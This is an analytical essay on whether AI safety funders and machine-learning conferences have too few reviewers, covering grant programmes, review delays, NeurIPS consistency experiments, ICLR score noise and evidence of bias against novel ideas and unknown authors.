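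*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, limited applicants to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five of the team's earlier research outputs. Reviewers were to judge whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. The deadline was 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to announce the results on 17 September.

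Reading 800 applications once, at 15 minutes each, takes 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. A government institute can manage that, and reviewers could have started before the deadline. But the institute set the date before it knew how many people would apply. Unless it added reviewers or let the date slip, each extra application left less time for the others.

Every shortlisted team then worked for four weeks with a *research sponsor*, an expert who helped improve the proposal. A panel that did not include the team's sponsor made the final assessment. Applicants get more support this way than at most funders, which allow one attempt and offer no help, but each shortlisted team takes a lot of expert time.

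The institute does not explain why it shortlisted 101 teams. It may have found only 101 proposals good enough, had sponsors for about that many, or worked backwards from its budget. The budget was £15 million when applications opened and £27 million when the institute announced the awards. The 60 grants average £450,000, so the original budget would have paid for about 33 of them, and funding all 101 teams would have cost about £45 million. Money could therefore explain why 41 teams failed at the final stage. It is a weaker explanation for the roughly 700 rejections at the first stage, because the shortlist was three times as long as the original budget could support.

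A low success rate does not show whether a funder turns down good proposals for lack of time. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants and Astral Codex Ten about 6.4%. *Strengthening AI resilience*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an earlier round in which the institute made 20 awards from over 300 applications, or just under 7%. Rates this low could result from little money, few reviewers, or mostly weak proposals.

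Rejected applicants may not get another chance soon. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Waiting for an answer

Delay is easier to measure than wrongful refusal, but funders mostly publish their targets. Two further examples are Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call from autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, and Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which takes applications all year and reviews them quarterly.

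| Programme | First answer | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance (closed) | Within 3 weeks of the short application | Within 3 weeks of the full proposal, on whether to start an investigation |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | 1 week after the deadline | 3 to 5 weeks after the full application |
| Astralis Foundation | Within 4 weeks | Within 8 weeks |
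| Foresight Institute | No separate target | Within 8 weeks of the quarterly deadline |

Someone who applies to the Foresight Institute the day after a deadline could wait almost five months for an answer, even if the institute meets its target. Coefficient Giving's targets look faster, but they cover only the time before an investigation begins. It also warned that answers might take longer if applications surged while staff were busy. None of these funders lists actual waiting times alongside its targets, which would show whether queues grow when more people apply.

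### Why do good organisations still need money?

Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser's post with an objection that got more votes on the forum than the post itself. He asked why, if a missing grantmaker leaves millions of dollars idle, funders don't give the money to well-known organisations. Such grants should need little investigation. Alexander named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, which trains safety researchers.

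He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires people from the AI safety community as temporary evaluators. They spend a month or two looking into applications and direct millions of dollars, largely by finding organisations that seem good and short of money. Alexander has been one of these evaluators. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if grantmaking is too hard for temporary staff, SFF should stop.

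Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five organisations but offered several reasons why a good one might still lack money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving but find other money harder to raise. Its extra spending may do some good, but less than the funder requires. It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, when staff don't have time to investigate it again every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to examine. Sometimes Coefficient Giving has just approved a large grant and people have not heard about it yet.

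Only the repeat investigations and the queue depend on staff time. The funder's required return is a merit bar, and an organisation's wish for other donors has nothing to do with reviewers. Muehlhauser did not say how often each reason applies, so the reply weakens Alexander's objection but doesn't show how large the shortage is. It implies that even organisations the funder knows and likes have to wait. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year.

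Muehlhauser said that SFF had backed some projects about which he knew discouraging facts, and wondered whether evaluators with more time would have agreed. Alexander's dilemma leaves out the possibility that quick evaluation could do more good than harm overall and still make mistakes that a slower funder would avoid. One commenter suggested an easy improvement: Coefficient Giving could tell SFF which of Muehlhauser's reasons applied to each organisation, so that SFF could confidently fund those that were only waiting for review.

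### Are there too few grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor, doubted that the field needs more grantmakers. He assumed about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and 50 on awarding grants, which makes 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. That seems a light load, especially since many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and many grants are renewals.

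A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posted as "cb" answered that 1,400 is probably too low and that the ratio matters little anyway, because the relevant number is how many people *could* work on AI safety if someone funded them. Renewals can also take time, because grantmakers help organisations plan, hire and expand.

The reply is right about the ratio, at least as a measure of review load. The ratio counts the people funders have already supported, but reviewers have to read every application. The Alignment Project alone received 800 in six weeks. Abramovitch made a better point in his second comment, that a shortage of good ways to spend money does not mean more people should become grantmakers. They might do more good by starting the missing projects themselves.

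Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, which would leave few good proposals for a busy funder to overlook. Muehlhauser's post partly supports him, since it gives a lack of good applications in critical areas as a reason for active grantmaking. Scher wanted evidence that active grantmaking works before accepting that funders need more staff for it. Hazell's post offers examples of successful grants, including $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now takes around 100 scholars at a time. A funder picked these examples after they had succeeded, so they don't show how often such grants fail.

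Scher and Hazell may both be right if obviously strong proposals are rare and promising but uncertain ones are common. The uncertain ones need a reviewer's time, but new staff may not give them much of it. Muehlhauser expected his own team to spend most of the extra time from the 2026 hiring round on strategy and the search for founders, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. Coefficient Giving could therefore grow considerably and still refuse many of the same applicants.

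Hiring is also a bottleneck. In May 2026 Muehlhauser extended the deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. In June, however, an unsuccessful candidate posted what appears to be the funder's rejection email, which put the number of applications at more than 1,500. Muehlhauser had explained that the funder often fills fewer posts than planned because too few candidates clear its bar, "as far as we can assess" with limited effort on both sides, and because managers have little time to supervise weaker hires. Hazell added that a manager can check a researcher's work before publication but can't check a grantmaker's judgement as quickly. By Hazell's count, the number of programme staff roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022 and grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years, or about 26% to 36% a year.

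### Reviewing faster, or letting others review

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate less. In the earlier journal example, a fifth of cases are good, careful reviewers misjudge 10% and hasty ones 20%. Suppose the same figures apply to a funder with plenty of money but only 400 hours, and that a careful review takes ten hours and a quick one four. With careful reviews, the funder examines 40 proposals and backs about 7 good ones and 3 bad ones. With quick reviews, it examines 100 and backs 16 good ones and 16 bad ones.

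Whether quick or careful reviews are better depends on how much harm a bad grant does. If a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, careful reviews produce 4 units of net benefit and quick reviews produce none. If it does a quarter as much harm, quick reviews produce 12 units and careful reviews 6.4. The two are equal when the harm from a bad grant is about 69% of the benefit from a good one. The argument for speed is strong when the money would otherwise go unspent, because a grant that achieves nothing then does little harm. It is weaker for projects that could do real damage, for instance by publicising a dangerous technique or discrediting a policy.

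In June 2026, Hazell replied to Buhl that, as far as one person could tell, AI safety funders were investigating less rigorously than a year before. Investigating less can't save all of the work, because a grant's legal and administrative tasks hardly depend on its size, as another commenter pointed out. Choosing at random among proposals above the bar, as someone else suggested, wouldn't help much either, because staff would first have to identify those proposals.

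SFF uses temporary evaluators to add reviewing hours when applications arrive, without creating permanent jobs. Lightcone Commons, a platform whose developers had worked on SFF's process, offers donors something similar. Evaluators with a record of good choices vet applications and look for new projects, and donors who trust them can share the cost of a grant. Donors commit nothing in advance, so they keep control over what they fund, but an evaluator's work is wasted if no donor funds the project. The platform had completed its first round by late November 2026.

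In *regranting*, a funder gives budgets to individuals, who award the money on their own judgement. This removes most of the central review. It suits small grants, which take nearly as long to assess as large ones. A grantmaker who tried to award $30 million a year in grants of $50,000 would have to make 600 of them, more than two every working day.

Small grants are also the purpose of grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects that need money. Its lead developer argues in *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) that each new donor now has to gather the same information privately and from scratch. If experienced reviewers published their opinions, one hour of work could serve many donors, and people who wrote good reviews could later manage budgets of their own. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a first round of grants of $5,000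 to $50,000. Three reviewers, including Abramovitch, aimed to make all decisions within a month, and the organisers set aside $100,000 of the money for the best commenters to award.

Brooks acknowledged that public reviewing might lead applicants to try to please the crowd, and that criticism could hurt people. One reader worried that reviewers would copy the first few comments or favour well-known names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately first. Brooks had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for the first round. The round's funder, Anton Makiievskyi, told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be more money than great applicants. If he is right, more reviewers will mostly find the same few projects sooner.

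None of these schemes has yet published a comparison of its grants with those of a slower funder. A fair test would give the same applications to temporary evaluators, regrantors and full-time staff, then follow up the projects they disagreed on.

### After Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and much of the resulting wealth is meant for charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the commitments at about $144 billion at the share price of 23 November. That total covers a company fund, shares pledged by employees and the company's matching gifts, and includes giving to causes of every kind. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares but can withdraw those pledges.

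Little of this money can reach AI safety funders yet. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for its fund, and its founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Donors can then leave the proceeds in charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying out.

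Even a small part of the $144 billion would strain the present staff. If donors gave 1% of it to AI safety in one year, distributing the money would take 48 grantmakers who each moved $30 million, roughly as many as the whole field has now. At $100 million each, 14 or 15 would be enough, but they would have to favour large grants to organisations they already knew. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organisation "might grow a lot" to spend faster, though Berger did not expect it to dominate.

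More money would not necessarily reach the groups that feel neglected. A week after the flotation, Gates (2026), who used to run an organisation that campaigns among the public, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that such organisations remained very underfunded and needed money within weeks, not months. Funders may have had no time to examine these groups, or they may have thought other work more useful. More reviewers would help only in the first case.

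Funding could also fall sharply. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that several of the field's main donors depend heavily on AI investments. After such a crash, funders would be short of money again and might have more grantmakers than they needed. Peter Slattery, commenting on Hazell's post, would accept that risk and wants funders to train so many capable grantmakers that some are occasionally idle.

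## How much of a peer-review decision is luck, and does a heavier load make it worse?

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS tested its review process by having two committees independently judge the same papers. If a decision depends on which committee reviews the paper, it is partly luck. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two tests, so comparing them also gives some idea of whether growth makes luck more important.

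### More papers, and more reviewers

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025, by its organisers' counts. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 for 2026, a second-hand figure from RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre that publishes conference statistics alongside its own accepted papers. Other conferences are growing as fast. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 12,107 submissions in 2025 (RIKEN AIP, 2025) and 23,918 in 2026 (RIKEN AIP, 2026). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026).

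Review load did not grow the same way, because the conferences recruited more reviewers. NeurIPS had 1.14 papers per reviewer in 2014, at most 1.14 in 2021 and 1.05 in 2025. (The 2025 figure uses the programme chairs' count of 20,518 reviewers. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921, which would make it 0.98.) Each paper gets at least three reviews, so a typical reviewer reads three or four papers. At ICLR in 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each.

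The number of accepted papers also kept pace with submissions. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021, 25.8% in 2024 according to RIKEN AIP (2024), and 24.5% in 2025. ICML's acceptance rate fell only from 26.9% to 26.6% while its submissions doubled. So these conferences have not had to become much more selective as submissions grew, as a funder with a fixed number of grants would.

### The same papers, judged twice

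Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and had each group review the same 170 randomly chosen papers. For the second experiment, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues copied a tenth of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, as they report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Neither committee knew the other existed, whereas in 2014 the area chairs, who oversaw the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates.

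| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would therefore have failed with different reviewers. Had the committees drawn lots, about three quarters would have failed.

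Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Counting the committees as agreeing whenever an area chair had marked a paper as one that could move up or down a step lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Chairs later commented on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of their answers they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. More reviewing time might prevent that kind of disagreement, but it would do little about differences in taste.

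Reviewers could also flag papers for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. AI safety reviewers have a similar task when they must pick out a few worrying cases from a large pile, and agreement on acceptance decisions may overstate how well people do it.

Authors probably added to the disagreement in 2021. Some wrote detailed replies only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, and in 50 cases they left comments only on the copy with the higher scores.

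### What reviewers share

Cortes and Lawrence split each review score into three parts: a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the particular opinion a variance of 1.27, so about half of the variation left after correcting for harshness was personal opinion.

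The duplicated papers suggest that luck accounted for more than half of the variation in single scores. With a shared variance of 1.28 and a reviewer-specific variance of 1.27, the average scores of two committees of three reviewers should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that only about 29% of the variation in single scores was shared. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper, which could explain why they agree with each other more than with reviewers on the other committee.

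Grant reviewers can agree even less. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) cites a study by Jerrim and de Vries of 4,000 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council. Some correlations between reviewers were only 0.2, and one bad review cut a proposal's chances by about half, even if the other reviewers liked it. When one bad review does that much damage, adding reviewers doesn't simply average out the noise, because each added reviewer might dislike the proposal.

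Agreement does not show that reviewers are right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both counted references would agree perfectly. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared the scores papers had received with the number of citations. Among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, and among the rejected papers they could trace it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes any correlation smaller. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. When a surge of applications raises the cutoff, a reviewing body has to rank strong ones.

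### Why a stricter cutoff leaves more to luck

Even if reviewers stay equally accurate, a larger share of accepted papers get in by luck when the acceptance rate is lower. Suppose that each committee's scores follow a normal distribution. If a committee accepts the top 22.7% of papers, the average accepted paper scores 0.58 standard deviations above the cutoff. If it accepts the top 3.1%, that margin shrinks to 0.39. The noise in the scores stays the same size, so a second committee is more likely to reject a paper that the first accepted. There are also far more papers just below a high cutoff than above it, and these could take the rejected papers' places.

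Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could change to check what would have happened in the 2021 experiment with other cutoffs. The next table compares their results with a calculation that assumes normally distributed scores and uses the correlation of 0.586 between the committees' average final scores in that experiment.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Calculated from scores alone | If both chose at random |
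|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 40% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 49% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 55% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 74% | 96.9% |

The bottom row covers papers that the committees chose for a talk or special mention. One set of committees chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. The calculation accounts for most of the fall in agreement, but not all of it. Chairs picked these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is more a matter of taste than soundness is. According to Arbuzov and colleagues' reading of the 2021 results, about a quarter of the choices would have matched if the chairs had taken the highest-scoring papers. Total disagreement falls as the cutoff rises, to 5.8% in the bottom row, but only because both committees reject almost everything.

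Funders often work at the strict end of this table. The UK's Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants. If its reviewers agreed as well as the NeurIPS committees did, a second panel would choose about a third of the 60 funded projects again. With three reviewers per proposal whose agreement is 0.2, it would choose about a quarter. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured agreement among the programme's reviewers, and the programme helped shortlisted teams improve their proposals before the final decision.

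A shortage of space has the same effect as any other stricter cutoff. The senior area chairs who complained about NeurIPS 2025 estimated that 300 to 400 papers recommended by area chairs were at risk. The programme chairs replied that they ended comfortably below the venue's capacity. Both accounts could be true, because some senior area chairs may have cut more papers than they needed to after the programme chairs told them about the limit. Accepting another 400 papers would have raised the acceptance rate from 24.5% to 26.4%, so even on the critics' figures, the cuts would have made the results only slightly more arbitrary.

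Conferences could reduce luck by adding reviewers, but this would take much more of reviewers' time. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effect with a model fitted to the two experiments. With three reviews, a paper whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 74% of the time. With eight, it gets in 90% of the time, but at an assumed two hours per review, each paper takes 16 hours to review instead of 6. At that rate, NeurIPS 2026 already needed about 184,000 hours of reviewing.

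### Did growth make NeurIPS noisier?

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that peer-review decisions had become more arbitrary by 2021 as the field grew, although many researchers had complained that they had. The result counts against a large effect of growth, but the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. Given the number of papers in each experiment, the true change in disagreement could be anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 4.

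The 2021 disagreement rate also depends on how withdrawn papers are counted. That year, 118 duplicated papers were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews, and the analysis counts them all as agreements. Without them, disagreement was 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 figure, and the rise could be as large as about 8 points. But most of the withdrawn papers had probably done badly with both committees, so leaving them out overstates the disagreement.

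A more serious problem is that reviewers had no more papers each in 2021 than in 2014. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a conference recruits reviewers in proportion to its submissions. This is relevant to one part of Bergstrom and Gross's feedback model, in which editors who need more reviewers have to use less accurate ones, because NeurIPS found several thousand extra reviewers without an obvious loss of consistency. But it cannot show what would have happened if the 1,474 reviewers from 2014 had tried to review all 9,122 papers, at about 19 reviews each.

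It also does not cover the period since 2021, when submissions have more than tripled. The NeurIPS chairs believe this growth now adds noise. In 2025 they had to appoint more first-time area chairs, many of whom had nominated themselves. They also gave less weight to reviewers' preferences about which papers to read, because some people had used these to collude, and relied more on automatic matching, which they thought also added noise. The chairs were in a good position to notice such problems, but they did not report measuring the effect on decisions.

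### The ICLR estimate

ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, so Tang and colleagues could follow disagreement there from year to year. They used about 35,000 papers from 2017 to 2025, each with at least two scores, and estimated the noise as follows:

1. They converted the scores from ICLR's 1 to 10 scale to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For each paper, they calculated the standard deviation of its scores.
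3. They divided this by the square root of the number of reviews, because averaging *n* independent scores reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*.
4. They averaged the results for each year, then fitted a line relating the logarithm of noise to the logarithm of the number of papers. They left out 2020 as unusual.

The line's slope is about 0.06, so noise rises by about 4% when submissions double. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of papers in the data rose from 489 to 11,513, and the estimated noise rose from 0.055 to 0.066.

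ICLR also raised the number of reviews per paper over this period, from about 3 to 4.1, which hid some of the growth in disagreement. The spread among individual reviewers rose faster, from 0.096 to 0.132, and the same kind of line fitted to it has a slope of about 0.11. Partly for this reason, Tang and colleagues consider 0.06 a lower bound on the effect of load.

But the estimate could easily be too high. The spread did not climb steadily as the conference grew. Apart from 2020, it stayed between 0.096 and 0.112 through 2021, jumped to 0.131 in 2022, and then hardly changed while the number of papers more than tripled. In 2021, reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10, but from 2022 ICLR limited them to 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so two people who would once have given a paper 6 and 7 might now give it 6 and 8. The 2020 form offered only 1, 3, 6 and 8, which probably explains that year's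 unusually large spread. Tang and colleagues attribute it to COVID-19, but ICLR sent out its 2020 decisions in December 2019.

The estimate also leaves out the number of reviewers, so even with a constant rating form, it would show how noise changes with a conference's size, not with each reviewer's workload. Submissions rose every year, so the data cannot separate the effect of size from that of other trends, such as a wider range of topics. In their simulations, Tang and colleagues assume a value of 8, more than a hundred times their estimate, and describe it as illustrative.

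Data from 2026 will be hard to add to the series. After someone leaked the names of many authors and reviewers, ICLR reset all scores to their values before authors replied and gave every paper a new area chair. It also ran two detectors to find AI-written reviews. Reviewers who rely on the same AI model may agree more often without judging any better.

### Reviewers in a hurry

Late reviews give a rough idea of how time pressure affects reviewing. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviews submitted after the 2014 deadline with those submitted on time. Late reviewers wrote shorter reviews, were less confident and gave higher scores, though each difference was small, at around 5%. Agreement between the two committees dipped while late reviews were coming in and recovered during discussion, but with so few papers this may have been chance. Late reviewers may also differ from punctual ones in ways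 unrelated to haste, and some had received their papers late.

If haste does make reviewers more generous, a heavier load would lower the bar as well as make decisions noisier. Similarly, the NeurIPS chairs noticed in 2025 that reviewers raised their scores just to end long exchanges with authors, then kept quiet or criticised the paper in private. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in long sessions.

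NeurIPS has measured how often two committees disagree, and its data suggest that under a stricter cutoff each would reject a larger share of the papers the other accepted. The claim that overworked referees disagree more is an inference from the conference's growth, late reviews and evidence from other settings. The emergency-department records are the most direct evidence of these, because congestion varied while the task stayed the same.

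NeurIPS could test whether a heavier load makes reviewers disagree more. Its 2021 form required reviewers to state how many hours they had spent on each paper, so the organisers could check whether committees that spent less time disagreed more. That would still leave some doubt, because reviewers choose how long to spend and difficult papers take longer. A better test would randomly assign reviewers either three or six papers and have two committees with the same workload judge each paper. The organisers would need about 1,200 duplicated papers at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 23% to 28%. The two groups together would make up 8% of the submissions in 2026, a smaller share than NeurIPS duplicated in either earlier experiment.

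## What kinds of proposal lose when reviewers are short of time?

Bias does more lasting damage than random mistakes because the same kind of project keeps losing. Random mistakes hurt all proposals of the same quality about equally, and a good project that loses this year may win next year. Studies have found evidence of bias against unfamiliar ideas and unknown authors, and some evidence that a case's place in the pile affects its chances. But in most of these studies every reviewer had about the same amount to read, so they cannot show whether a shortage of time makes the bias worse.

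### Unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers can quickly judge a proposal that extends known work, because they can compare it with earlier projects. With an unfamiliar idea, they have to work out from scratch what could go wrong and what success would be worth, and they may need to argue about it. Reviewers who are short of time therefore have reason to choose proposals that are easier to judge.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a grant competition at a US medical school. The organisers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals, each about six pages long, to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together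 in the published literature.

Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored badly. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel, after controlling for topic, the applicant's publication record and text features such as length. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap didn't arise because harsh reviewers happened to get the novel proposals, but Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that the novel proposals may have been worse. Every reviewer evaluated 15 proposals, so the experiment didn't test the effect of workload.

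It also showed that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, probably because experts notice more flaws. The difference between the closest reviewer and the most distant was about a point. If a funder's only specialist works on hardware security and generalists review everything else, the hardware proposals will tend to get lower scores simply because a better-informed person read them.

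*Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) uses data from a large engineering consultancy where reviewers' workload did vary. The firm's staff submitted 556 research proposals between 2006 and 2008, and panels of senior engineers decided how much of the requested money to give each one. A panel considered 44 proposals at a time on average, but sometimes as many as 118. Proposals averaged 1,333 characters, or roughly 220 words, so they were closer to a triage summary than to a full grant application.

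Projects of middling novelty received the largest share of what they asked for, and this preference was stronger when panels had more to read. The published coefficients imply that when workload rose by one standard deviation, a project at the 90th percentile of novelty lost about 6 percentage points of its requested money, compared with a project at the most favoured level. (This ignores the fact that awards cannot fall below zero or exceed the full request.)

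Busy panels seem to have favoured moderately novel projects at the expense of both more and less novel ones. Criscuolo and colleagues conclude that such panels retreat to incremental work, but by the same calculation, a rather ordinary project at the 25th percentile of novelty lost about 7 points. They also report that the most favoured level of novelty fell as workload rose. The test statistic given for this shift, −0.160, is far too small to support the claim, though it may be a misprint.

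The researchers controlled for the money each panel had left, the year and the panel itself, but busy meetings may have differed from quiet ones in other ways. They also could not see how the projects turned out, so they cannot rule out that the panels were right to avoid the most novel ones. Panels with more varied expertise treated novel projects more favourably, perhaps because they were more likely to have a member who understood each project.

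*Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) reports a similar pattern in a much larger dataset, covering 922 organisations' responses to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. Organisations were less likely to pay attention to suggestions that were far from what they already knew, especially when many suggestions were competing for attention. The two studies share an author but use different data, so together they make the link between load and novelty more believable than either would alone.

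Quotas may be part of the explanation, along with lack of reading time. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka adds that many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions. Staff with a quota will pick ideas that are easy to carry out, even if they have read all the others.

### Well-known names

An applicant's name is a tempting screening signal because it takes only a second to read. A panel member at the engineering firm told Criscuolo and colleagues that on proposals outside electrical engineering, "I will be somewhat influenced by who's made the application", and even more by who had commented on it.

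Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how seeing authors' names affected reviews at a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, let only one group see who had written the papers, and assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. If a paper had an even chance of a favourable review with the names hidden, showing them would raise that chance to about 62%, 61% and 68% respectively.

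Reviewers who could see authors' names also volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and preferred those from top universities and companies. This complicates the main result, because reviewers in the two groups may have chosen the same paper for different reasons. *The role of author identities in peer review* points to published criticism of the experiment's design and methods. Both groups wrote the same number of reviews per paper, so load did not vary here either.

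Hiding names may achieve less than these odds suggest. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a later study in which hiding names reduced the advantage of prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped, and made reviewers disagree more. Reviewers may look more consistent when they can see a famous name because they all lean the same way. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that anonymous review at a conference on decision-making research narrowed the gap for Asian first authors, but women and early-career applicants scored slightly worse. At that conference, differences between individual reviewers had by far the largest effect.

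The best evidence on how authors' names matter when attention is scarce comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes technical standards for the internet. It announced each new draft standard in an email that listed the authors. Around 2000, clerks struggling with a growing number of drafts began to replace some names with "et al.", especially in the rush before meetings. Which names they left out therefore had little to do with the authors' ability.

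Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this to study 3,719 drafts people had submitted on their own initiative. They treated authors who had chaired an IETF working group as high-status. A chair's name in the announcement raised the chance of publication by 10 percentage points, from a base of 5.5%. When "et al." hid the name, the advantage over other drafts with hidden names was 3.4 points. The visible name therefore accounted for about two thirds of the advantage, and Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, put that share at up to three quarters.

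IETF members received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, or more than 1,800 pages in all. Drafts by chairs came up on fewer mailing lists when the email announcing them hid the chair's name. Anyone who opened a draft could see all its authors on the first page, so the name in the email probably mattered by persuading people to open the draft.

Names made no difference for another 1,326 drafts, which came from the working groups themselves and received much more scrutiny. This supports the idea that people rely on reputation when they can't look closely, although working-group drafts also differed in other ways, and 47% of them were published. The volume of submissions determined when names disappeared, but the researchers did not compare how much a visible name helped in busy weeks with how much it helped in quiet ones.

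Relying on names can be reasonable. If reviewers had held chairs to a lower standard, the chairs' published drafts should have been worse than other people's. Simcoe and Waguespack found that later IETF standards cited the chairs' work more often and patents cited it about equally often, while the results for academic journals were unclear. They tentatively concluded that the names carried information about quality. A funder that sorts by track record may therefore choose better projects on average but still miss most of the good ones from people it has never heard of.

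### Rejection at a glance

Many journals reject most papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. *Science* rejects about 80% of submissions this way, according to the University of Vermont. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* describes the typical desk rejection as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the rest. When several editors of the same journal screened the same papers independently, they agreed only modestly.

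Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected all 14 of the papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without review. But most manuscripts met the same fate. At least one journal rejected 772 of them (77%) without review, according to a news report quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014). At that rate, about 11 of any 14 manuscripts chosen at random would have been rejected without review. As far as one can tell from 14 cases, the editors' first look did no better than chance at keeping the most successful papers.

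Quick rejection did better with the other papers in the medical study, and on average the papers rejected without review later received fewer citations than those editors sent to referees. Quick rejection can also catch specific weaknesses. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) found that results that only just reach statistical significance were more common among desk-rejected papers than among those sent for review. Such results may be a sign that authors tried several analyses and chose the best. Cortes and Lawrence found the same pattern in full reviews at NeurIPS, where scores identified weak papers better than they ranked strong ones. The medical study did not examine editors' workload, so it can't show whether busier editors miss more.

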